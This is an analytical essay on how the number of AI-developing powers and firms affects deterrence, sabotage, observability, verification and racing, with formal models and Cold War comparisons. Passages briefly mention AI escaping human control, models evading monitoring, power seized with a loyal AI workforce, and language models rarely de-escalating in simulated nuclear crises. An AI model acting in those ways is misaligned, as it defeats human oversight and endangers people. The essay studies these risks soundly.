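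Resilience protects against any attacker, known or not. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack and carry on. A rival who expects sabotage to achieve little has less reason to try it. Mazarr similarly recommends backup facilities, better defences and a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Such protection is expensive because an attacker can choose the weakest point, so the defender has to protect them all.

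Resilience also undermines MAIM, since a well-protected developer can ignore its rivals' fears. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that others would see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers could withstand covert sabotage and cyberattacks, rivals would have only missile strikes left to threaten, which it considers dangerously unstable. Resilience makes peace more secure if the main danger is a premature attack, but it also removes one of the few ways other countries could stop a reckless developer.

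### Waiting for someone else to act

Russia's interest in sabotage might make MAIM more likely to work. On Delaney's figures, there is a 42 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6) that China feels threatened enough to act and does so. If Russia had the same chance independently, the chance that at least one of them acted would be 66 per cent, and the chance that the whole argument held would rise from 25 to 40 per cent.

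But they might not decide independently. If China expects Russia to act, it can avoid the expense and the risk of American retaliation, and Russia can reason the same way about China. This is buck-passing, which Waltz blamed for the weak response to Hitler. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the general problem in 1985 as the *volunteer's dilemma*, in which a group needs only one member to act but each member would prefer that someone else do it.

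Suppose n states could each stop a dangerous AI project. Every state gains b if at least one of them acts, and any state that acts pays c. A state that acts is sure of b − c. A state that waits gets b unless all the others wait as well. If each state waits with probability q, it has no reason to prefer either choice when

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

This gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), so the chance that nobody acts is q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If the loss from acting is a quarter of the gain (c/b = 0.25), the results are as follows.

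| Possible enforcers (n) | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

With two powers, one is developing the AI, so only the other can be an enforcer. It always acts if it would gain more than it would lose, as Waltz thought a superpower would. With three powers, there are two possible enforcers and a 6 per cent chance that neither acts. With six powers, and so five possible enforcers, the chance that none acts rises to 18 per cent. It never exceeds 25 per cent, however many powers there are.

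How much an enforcer would lose by acting matters at least as much as the number of enforcers. If attacking a nuclear-armed country would lose an enforcer half as much as it would gain, the chance that nobody acts is 25 per cent with two possible enforcers and 42 per cent with five. An agreement to share the losses from retaliation might therefore help more than reducing the number of powers.

The model assumes that the states are alike, decide at the same time and do not talk to each other. Real states differ, and China has much more to lose from an American lead than Britain or France does. If everyone knows that China will act, the others can safely wait, and the problem disappears. States can also wait to see whether anyone else has acted, though this is hard if the sabotage is secret and takes months to show results.

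More enforcers also raise the chance of an unnecessary attack. Suppose each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a rival is about to dominate the world, and attacks if it does. The chance of at least one mistaken attack is then 5 per cent with one enforcer and 23 per cent with five. This can happen when states judge the danger separately, because the most frightened government may attack without the others' agreement. States that agree about the danger may instead fail to act, each expecting another to do it.

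### Balancing against a leader

The opposite argument is that several strong developers are safer than one or two because the others can stop any one of them from dominating. Hendrycks and colleagues use the name "Multipolar Strategy" for their overall approach, which includes both deterring rivals and keeping up with them. *Demonstrating Restraint* credits them with the idea of deliberately preserving an international balance of AI capabilities so that no state gets a decisive advantage. Mazarr rejects their threats of sabotage but shares this aim. He wants the United States to avoid falling decisively behind, while giving China enough confidence in its position that it does not feel driven to attack.

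Wagner's three-state model gives the argument some theoretical support. In it, a third state rescues the victim because it would otherwise be the next to fall. AI developers can also balance against a leader in ways that armies cannot, by pooling chips, sharing research or copying the leader's model. One commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article observed that stealing a rival's model can narrow the gap between states, and so weaken the reason for a more violent response.

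Weaker states can balance against a leader only if their combined strength can match it. If the leader has 40 per cent of the world's computing power and three others have 20 per cent each, the three can outmatch it together. But the United States has received 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022, leaving 28 per cent for China and every other country combined. Many of those countries are American allies and might prefer American leadership to a coalition with China.

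Balance is much more realistic among American companies, because none is far ahead and the lead often changes. This may offer some protection inside the United States. Fearon cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on the danger that a head of state, a general or the leader of an AI project might seize power with an AI workforce loyal to one person. Seizing power this way would be harder if the army, the courts and the press used systems from different companies. The balance offers other countries less protection, because the US government has legal power over all of these companies.

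Speed is a second weakness. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman of OpenAI about doing a decade's worth of research in a year. If one developer reached that pace while its rivals did not, a six-month lead would soon equal five years of ordinary progress. Its rivals might lose any chance to catch up shortly after being its equals. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment will give anyone complete control.

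Mazarr's view fits the usual delay between an invention and its use in factories or armies. It fits software less well, since a developer with enough chips can immediately make thousands of copies of an AI that does better research. Spreading AI capability among many developers protects reasonably well against a slow rise to dominance but poorly against a sudden one. It also gives every trailing developer a reason to hurry and take less care, whereas a country that hides its missile submarines better does not force others to be less careful with theirs.

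### What nuclear weapons still prevent

The danger of domination depends heavily on whether an AI leader could overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that it could, or at least that governments will act as if it could. In this view, the winner's advantage is so large that each government would rather launch an unsafe AGI than let the other be first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result, but its model assumes that the loser keeps almost nothing, so it is not evidence that nuclear weapons would fail to protect the loser.

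Fearon thinks they would protect it. Besides the complexity of a disarming strike, he points out that a cyberattack on an enemy's command system would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Missile defence is harder still, because the defender has to stop nearly everything, while an attacker can add decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. If AI made the oceans transparent, the nuclear powers could move their submarines into large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy ships.

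Nuclear weapons also change what it takes to win. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker state can therefore win if it cares more about the outcome.

Domination is also harder when there are several nuclear powers. If an AI leader had a 90 per cent chance of disarming any one rival, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 73 per cent chance of disarming three at once and a 27 per cent chance of suffering nuclear retaliation. If it attacked them one at a time, the first attack would warn the others. A Chinese government with a large lead in AI would have to consider Russian, British, French and Indian forces as well as American ones.

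Fearon's confidence depends on countermeasures arriving in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and does not expect to finish it until 2031. Even modest changes to warheads usually take a decade. If AI greatly speeds up science and industry, an attacker might develop new methods faster than a defender can replace its equipment. But some countermeasures are quicker, such as sending more submarines to sea or cutting computers off from outside networks, and the attacker also needs time to build and deploy whatever its AI designs. The delay is a good reason to start countermeasures early, but it does not show that a first strike would work.

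Fear of a first strike could be dangerous even if the strike would fail. Rendall and colleagues argue that states worried about losing their deterrent might become quick to fire in a crisis, and Fearon accepts that mutual fear during a crisis is a more likely danger than a planned attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect threatened governments to take dangerous precautions. These governments might let more officers order a launch, or set up "dead hand" systems that fire automatically if the leadership is killed. Each precaution would make retaliation more certain but also raise the risk of an accidental launch, and that risk would grow with every additional nuclear power that took such precautions.

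Governments may also rely on AI for advice in a crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The opponent de-escalated in only 25 per cent of the 268 cases where one model took nuclear-level action and the response could be tracked. This is worrying for anyone who wants to delegate such decisions to AI. It is weaker evidence about deterrence, because it covers only responses after a model had already crossed a nuclear threshold, and the models faced no real destruction.

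If Fearon is broadly right, the first claim in Delaney's version of MAIM is less likely to be true, because China could survive an American lead in superintelligence. China would then have less reason to attempt sabotage and more to fear from attempting it, since American nuclear weapons protect American data centres. Secure nuclear forces therefore restrain both an AI leader and the rivals who might want to stop it. They can't stop an AI system from escaping human control, so a country worried mainly about that would have as much reason for sabotage as before, even though sabotage would be just as dangerous.

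Nuclear deterrence also leaves an AI leader considerable freedom to act outside the territory of nuclear powers. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities over it. An AI leader with superior drones and cyberweapons might win such wars repeatedly. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if the United States lost the race, it could still defend its territory but could no longer police the world. Countries without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and South Korea, would then have to rely on an ally that might not be able to help them. They might build nuclear weapons themselves, which would increase the number of nuclear powers even if the number of AI powers stayed the same.

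## How well rivals can read each other's strength

A government can't deter a rival, balance against it or sabotage it in time without knowing roughly what the rival has. *Observability* is how accurately and quickly rivals can see one another's capabilities. Judging by the history, satellites and the size of missiles did more to make forces easier to read during the Cold War than the number of main powers did. According to the argument's second premise, forces were easier to read because there were only two main powers.

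### Counting missiles

Neither superpower could add a large nuclear force by surprise, because the other could see it being built. The largest Soviet missiles of the 1960s were more than 30 metres long, and crews spent months digging each silo and needed roads, fences and heavy machinery. Missile submarines came out of a few known shipyards. In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from a Corona spy satellite, which had photographed more Soviet territory in one mission than all the earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. New pictures every few weeks were enough to reveal a silo before it was ready.

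The SALT agreements of 1972 protected this kind of counting. Each side would check the other's compliance by *national technical means*: satellites, radars and other equipment operated from outside the other's territory. Each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately conceal its own forces. When American crews put shelters over Minuteman silos during building work, Soviet officials complained to a joint commission, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller.

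American and Soviet negotiators could limit only what satellites could photograph. A picture of a silo doesn't show how many warheads are on the missile inside, so the 1972 interim agreement counted launchers, and both countries went on adding warheads to each missile. The SALT II treaty of 1979 dealt with this by counting every missile as carrying several warheads if its type had been tested with several.

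### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union put the satellite Sputnik into orbit with a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. U-2 flights covered only part of the country, so American analysts worked out how many missiles Soviet industry could build and assumed that it would build them. In 1958 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the *missile gap*, the belief that the United States was falling behind. In September 1961, after several successful reconnaissance satellite missions, the analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, though the Soviet Union probably had four.

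By then Kennedy had expanded the American missile programme. The correction also carried risks. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was well ahead, and some historians think being exposed as weaker helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

There were two superpowers both before and after the first satellite pictures, so their number can't explain why the estimates improved. The same two rivals also found some weapons much easier to monitor than others. In the spring of 1972 the Soviet Union signed both the SALT agreements and the Biological Weapons Convention. It broadly kept to the missile limits, which satellites could check, but secretly broke the convention. Its biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people at sites that looked from above like ordinary research institutes and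 drug factories. American officials grew suspicious after anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

A third power has not made missiles much harder to count. In 2021 researchers in California used commercial satellite images to find about 120 silos under construction near Yumen, in north-western China. How well rivals can judge each other's strength in AI therefore depends largely on whether AI development is easy to observe, like a missile silo, or hard to observe, like the work inside a biological laboratory.

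### What outsiders can see of AI

Like missile silos, the physical parts of AI are relatively hard to hide. Chip companies report their sales, and analysts can estimate how much computing power each country has bought. Data centres need large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the biggest centres give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground.

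But outsiders can learn little about what a developer is doing with its chips by counting them. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. That was far less than outsiders had assumed, as Faisal reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. Using all of them, it could have finished a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days. However, it divides its chips among training, experiments and serving customers, and a satellite picture of the building looks the same whichever of these the chips are doing. The outside analysts had inferred what a rival had built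 from what it had the capacity to build, a mistake like the one behind the missile gap.

Algorithms are even harder to observe. A new training method may exist only in a few files and in the heads of the people who wrote it. Even someone standing in the data centre may not be able to tell what a training run is for, since the same chips can train a customer-service model or one that designs its own successor.

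Governments probably know more about their rivals' released AI models than the superpowers knew about the accuracy of each other's missiles. A Chinese official can pay for access to an American model and test it all day, whereas the Pentagon could not buy a Soviet missile and test-fire it. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American researchers can download and examine them.

Testing a developer's public models shows only what it had some time ago and was willing to sell. OpenAI has an internal model that predicts text better than its best released one, and Anthropic's best result on the same kind of measure also comes from a system it uses only internally. A rival could therefore test every public model thoroughly and still miss a developer's strongest one.

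Even outsiders invited to assess a developer can have trouble sharing what they find. In October 2026 Anthropic gave deep access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other AI developers. The number of competitors does matter here, because a secret that Anthropic keeps from OpenAI also stays hidden from the public and from foreign governments. A single national project would have fewer commercial secrets to protect, though it would presumably have military ones.

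METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to conclude from it, whereas the Soviet government knew how many missiles it had.

### Four problems for deterrence

These difficulties matter most for MAIM, under which states would sabotage a rival that came too close to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes four of them.

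1. Chips and data centres are poor proxies for progress, because better algorithms, model designs or uses of data can matter just as much.
2. Progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to notice and governments to act on.
3. Development takes place in many laboratories, some with several sites, and agencies may not be able to watch them all.
4. Watching a rival requires espionage, and a spy who can measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

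DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is the main example of the problem with using proxies to judge a rival's strength. Its Chinese developer built it with much less money and infrastructure than American frontier models needed. Officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

A government could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. It might also miss a new model design that put China far ahead. AI Frontiers adds that a government could spread false information to make its progress look slower. Khrushchev did the opposite and exaggerated Soviet strength to deter an attack, but under MAIM looking strong invites an attack. A company that needs investors still has a strong reason to exaggerate its progress, so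 a rival might have to interpret the company's boasts alongside its government's understatements.

Only the third problem depends much on the number of rivals, and the number of laboratories matters more here than the number of great powers. AI Frontiers counted at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States in 2025. If the United States and China each put all their AI work into one project, outsiders would have fewer places to watch, but they would still have to spy and rely on poor proxies, and they might still miss a sudden advance.

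Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM, since intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects anyway. Even if they are right, a policy of attacking whatever looks threatening makes each misreading more dangerous.

They also describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. If so, a capable intelligence service can read a developer's plans directly and has less need to infer them from chips. That makes the first and third problems less serious but the fourth worse, since whoever can read the plans can copy them. A developer that improves its security to prevent theft also becomes harder for rivals to read, which may alarm them.

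Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if AI progressed faster than they expect, states could set an earlier red line, with a wider margin for error. But states could enforce it only if they could see when someone crossed it, so this too depends on better ways of checking.

### More observers

More powers means more observers, which raises the risk of a mistaken attack, as the example of five enforcers showed, but also makes it more likely that someone will notice a real danger. Suppose each observer has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given period and a 40 per cent chance of missing a real breakout, meaning a rival's sudden move towards dominance. If n observers err independently, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, and the chance that all miss a breakout is 0.4ⁿ.

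| Observers | At least one false alarm | All miss a breakout | Two or more false alarms | Fewer than two notice a breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | – | – |
| 2 | 10% | 16% | 0.25% | 64% |
| 3 | 14% | 6.4% | 0.7% | 35% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% | 2.3% | 9% |

Governments can reduce the risk of a mistaken attack by acting only when at least two of them have raised the alarm. Five observers using this rule have a 2.3 per cent chance of a mistaken attack and a 9 per cent chance of missing a breakout, both lower than for a single observer. Two powers watching each other cannot use the rule, because each has only its own judgement of the other.

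The rule works only if the alarms are independent, and they aren't when governments share intelligence. If three governments rely on the same informant, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance that all three miss a breakout is 40 per cent instead of 6.4. If they share a source half the time and work separately the other half, the chance is about 23 per cent (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 6.4). Sharing also makes it less likely that any of them will raise a false alarm, but when a false alarm does occur, several governments will seem to support it.

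Reports from different governments can all rest on the same source, as they did before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence an invented story about mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and American officials relied on it without questioning him themselves. A government that heard about the laboratories from both Berlin and Washington might have thought it had two sources. Observers of AI also share many sources, such as commercial satellite images, public benchmarks and published estimates of chip sales. DeepSeek's success surprised leading AI developers as well as two administrations, which suggests that many observers had missed the same things.

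When there are more powers, each also has more rivals to watch. Two powers watching each other make two separate judgements, while five make 20. If each judgement has a 5 per cent chance of being a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 10 per cent with two powers and 64 per cent with five.

Two powers would still have a serious problem if real breakouts were rare. Suppose one is under way in only 2 per cent of the periods an observer examines. With the same error rates, the observer will raise a correct alarm in 1.2 per cent of periods and a false one in 4.9 per cent, so about four out of five alarms will be false. A government in that position would gain more from a second, independent look than from deciding faster.

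### Ways to check

In the Cold War, inspectors eventually supplemented satellites. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would similarly let AI developers prove to rivals what they are doing.

The most ambitious proposal builds inspection into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an extra processor attached to each AI chip, inside a casing that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. The processor could produce verifiable statements about what the chip had done, such as that a training run had followed agreed safety rules. It could also block work that broke those rules.

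Countries would have to trust the processor, so inspectors would watch the factories, test a random sample of finished devices and keep a registry of chips and data centres. If inspectors test a share p of all devices, the chance of catching at least one from a batch of n compromised devices is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testing one device in a thousand gives a 63 per cent chance of catching someone who slips in 1,000 compromised devices, and testing three in a thousand raises that to 95 per cent. This helps against a country trying to train a large model in secret, which would need far more than 1,000 chips. It does almost nothing to stop theft because, as Aarne and Petrie note, one compromised device might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system, and testing one in a thousand would catch that device only 0.1 per cent of the time.

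The design of a chip's security depends on how many parties distrust each other. If the United States and China did not trust each other's processors, each chip could carry one from each side and shut down whenever their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie think this would work best with a small number of blocs, "ideally two". In their example, a second processor raises security costs from 5 to 10 per cent of a chip's price. At 5 per cent per bloc, five blocs would bring the cost to 25 per cent, and engineers would have to make five rival designs work together. Countries outside the two blocs could also use the two-processor chips if they trusted the blocs not to collude.

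Other methods are simpler but confirm less.

| Method | What it could confirm | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Where a data centre is and roughly how big | What its chips are doing |
| Chip registry and location checks | That declared chips are where their owner says | Smuggled or undeclared chips |
| Processors attached to chips | That a run followed agreed rules | Runs on older chips |
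| Data-centre inspections | That a site matches its owner's declaration | Undeclared sites |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | What unreleased models can do | Work that the laboratory withholds |

Hendrycks and Khoja favour location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. AI Frontiers objects that AI may pass the points at which governments would need such tools before the tools are ready. Another difficulty is that nearly all the chips already in use lack the extra processors. A registry could cover the large clusters long before anyone could replace the chips.

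Evaluators who work inside the laboratories need no new hardware. Anthropic plans to admit several outside organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things Anthropic wants the public to be able to follow: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These are close to what a worried rival would most want to know. But Beijing would have to trust evaluators invited by an American company, and the redactions in METR's report suggest that commercial secrecy would limit what they could publish.

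### A common yardstick

SALT also needed a unit that both sides accepted, and the launcher served well enough. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested one for AI. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the average loss over n tokens is

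L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

and the perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Lower is better. Developers measure this after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and before *reinforcement learning*, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

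Pachocki proposed that developers commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they had improved their understanding and monitoring of AI by an agreed amount. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grew, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026).

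Loss captures some of the progress that satellites and chip counts miss, because it falls when a developer finds a better algorithm as well as when it uses more compute. OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models, which it had tested on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from these figures that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, or 7.1 times as fast.

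A foreign intelligence analyst could take that break as a sign that AI had begun to speed up AI research, which is what MAIM's supporters want to deter. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may come from the way OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its sample of test text was small. The published numbers are not enough to show which explanation is right, though they are far better information than the United States had about Soviet missiles in 1958.

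The earlier, flatter part of the curve may be more troubling for anyone judging a rival by loss alone. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning, but an observer with only the loss figures would have thought the company was making no progress.

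This is the main objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic's chief science officer published on 4 December along with Anthropic's own loss curve. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on a general capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
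| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound, which is what a government worried about a rival's hidden strength needs.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text with a Z is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. It may not even be clear whether some changes count as cheating, such as training a model to predict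 several tokens at once.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. SALT had the same problem when it froze the number of launchers but did not limit warheads. Negotiators responded by adding a rule about warheads, and Kaplan likewise wants to add measures rather than abandon the idea of a limit. He would track how capable models are after all their training, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

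Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much progress a measure based on perplexity would miss. Open-weight models with the same perplexity still gained capability 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models did overall (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed of the leading closed models, but if it holds for them, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

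The problem of comparing different laboratories is easier to solve. Each company divides text into tokens in its own way and tests on its own data, so only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves are comparable. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, for a total of 225. Another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.05, for a total of 210. The second model has a higher loss per token but predicted the passage better, because its total loss is lower. Dividing each total by the number of characters would correct for this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a common set of test texts. The third party would have to keep the texts secret so that developers could not train on them. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its flaws, but note that OpenAI has not said who would judge compliance.

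Publishing the figures also has a disadvantage that grows with the number of competitors. Pachocki acknowledged that they show OpenAI's rivals more clearly where the company stands. Anthropic responded with its own curve within two weeks, so the disadvantage is evidently not enough to prevent publication. But outsiders cannot verify either company's results, because they cannot run the unreleased models. They can measure an open-weight model without permission if its developer has also released the version from before reinforcement learning. Some Chinese developers are therefore easier to check on this measure than the American companies that proposed it.

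## How the number of competitors affects restraint

A developer that knows how strong its rivals are must still decide whether to slow down. In most formal models of that decision, extra competitors make restraint harder. How much harder depends on what a developer gains by skipping precautions and how soon its rivals would notice.

### Cutting corners to win

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman made the first formal case that extra AI teams raise the danger. In their model, n teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a *capability* c, which reflects its skill and resources and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ. It also chooses a *safety level* s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster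 with probability 1 − s.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. That costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting corners until the gain equals the cost, at s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is

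1 − μ/(en)

if μ is less than en, and zero otherwise. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so the danger it creates by cutting corners will probably never materialise, and it has little reason to be careful. If μ and e are both 1, the risk is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

Enmity matters as much as the number of teams, because the formula depends only on the product of the two. Ten teams with an enmity of 0.2 are exactly as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1.

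Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out the risk when each team knows only its own capability, and when everyone's capability is public. When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. This is as careful as it can be without letting the second team gain by taking bigger risks to overtake it. With n teams, the lead averages μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as teams are added. If μ is less than e, the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

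Their formulas give these risks of disaster when e = 1.

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 3, two teams | μ = 3, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 15% | 50% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 30% | 54% | 10% | 22% |

When μ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions, so the number of teams matters less in absolute terms. If each team knows only its own capability, five teams are actually safer than two once μ passes about 7.3. Only weak teams skip precautions then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

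The leading American AI companies are often only weeks apart, so one that spent an extra month on safety testing could lose first place. Their race therefore resembles one with a low μ, where skimping on safety matters more relative to capability and extra competitors do the most harm. The best Chinese developers are further behind, so skipping a month of tests would not put them in front.

Knowing more about capabilities raises the risk. With two teams and μ = 3, the risk is zero when nobody knows any team's capability, 15 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 30 per cent when all teams know everyone's. A team that finds a rival close behind drops its precautions, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands chooses a safety level that suits the average case. When enmity and μ are both low, however, making everyone's capability public can be safer than letting each team know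 only its own.

Enmity may be easier to reduce than the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every team to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. Losing is then less bad for a team, because it values those causes too. If the teams promise half, and regard money going to the causes as only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 falls to the equivalent of 0.56. With five teams, μ = 1 and public capabilities, this reduces the risk of disaster from 83 to 70 per cent, almost as much as if three of the five teams had dropped out. But a team that wins on this scale may be powerful enough to break its promise.

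### Dividing an industry

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors in *To regulate or not*, but they assume that teams copy whichever teams are doing well rather than calculate the best strategy. An unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, but has some probability of a setback that wipes out its earnings. If the prize for finishing first is much larger than anything teams earn along the way, everyone would be better off if all teams acted safely once that probability exceeds 33 per cent. But two competing teams settle on safe behaviour only once it exceeds 78 per cent. Between those figures, they race even though both would be better off if neither did.

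Adding teams widens this range because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 88 per cent for three teams and 94 per cent for five. In a long race, where earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, safe teams usually do well without regulation.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider firms that share a fixed pool of resources. Each firm divides its share between safety and speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first. When more firms share the pool, they spend more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

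When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out will suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could help explain why some executives warn about the dangers of AI while spending billions to develop it. They may also sincerely want regulation that slows everyone down, including themselves.

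The effect of limits on computing power also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer when there are few firms, because the firms spend part of them on safety, but more dangerous when there are many. A government that limited chips without reducing the number of developers would therefore lower the risk in a crowded industry but might raise it in a concentrated one.

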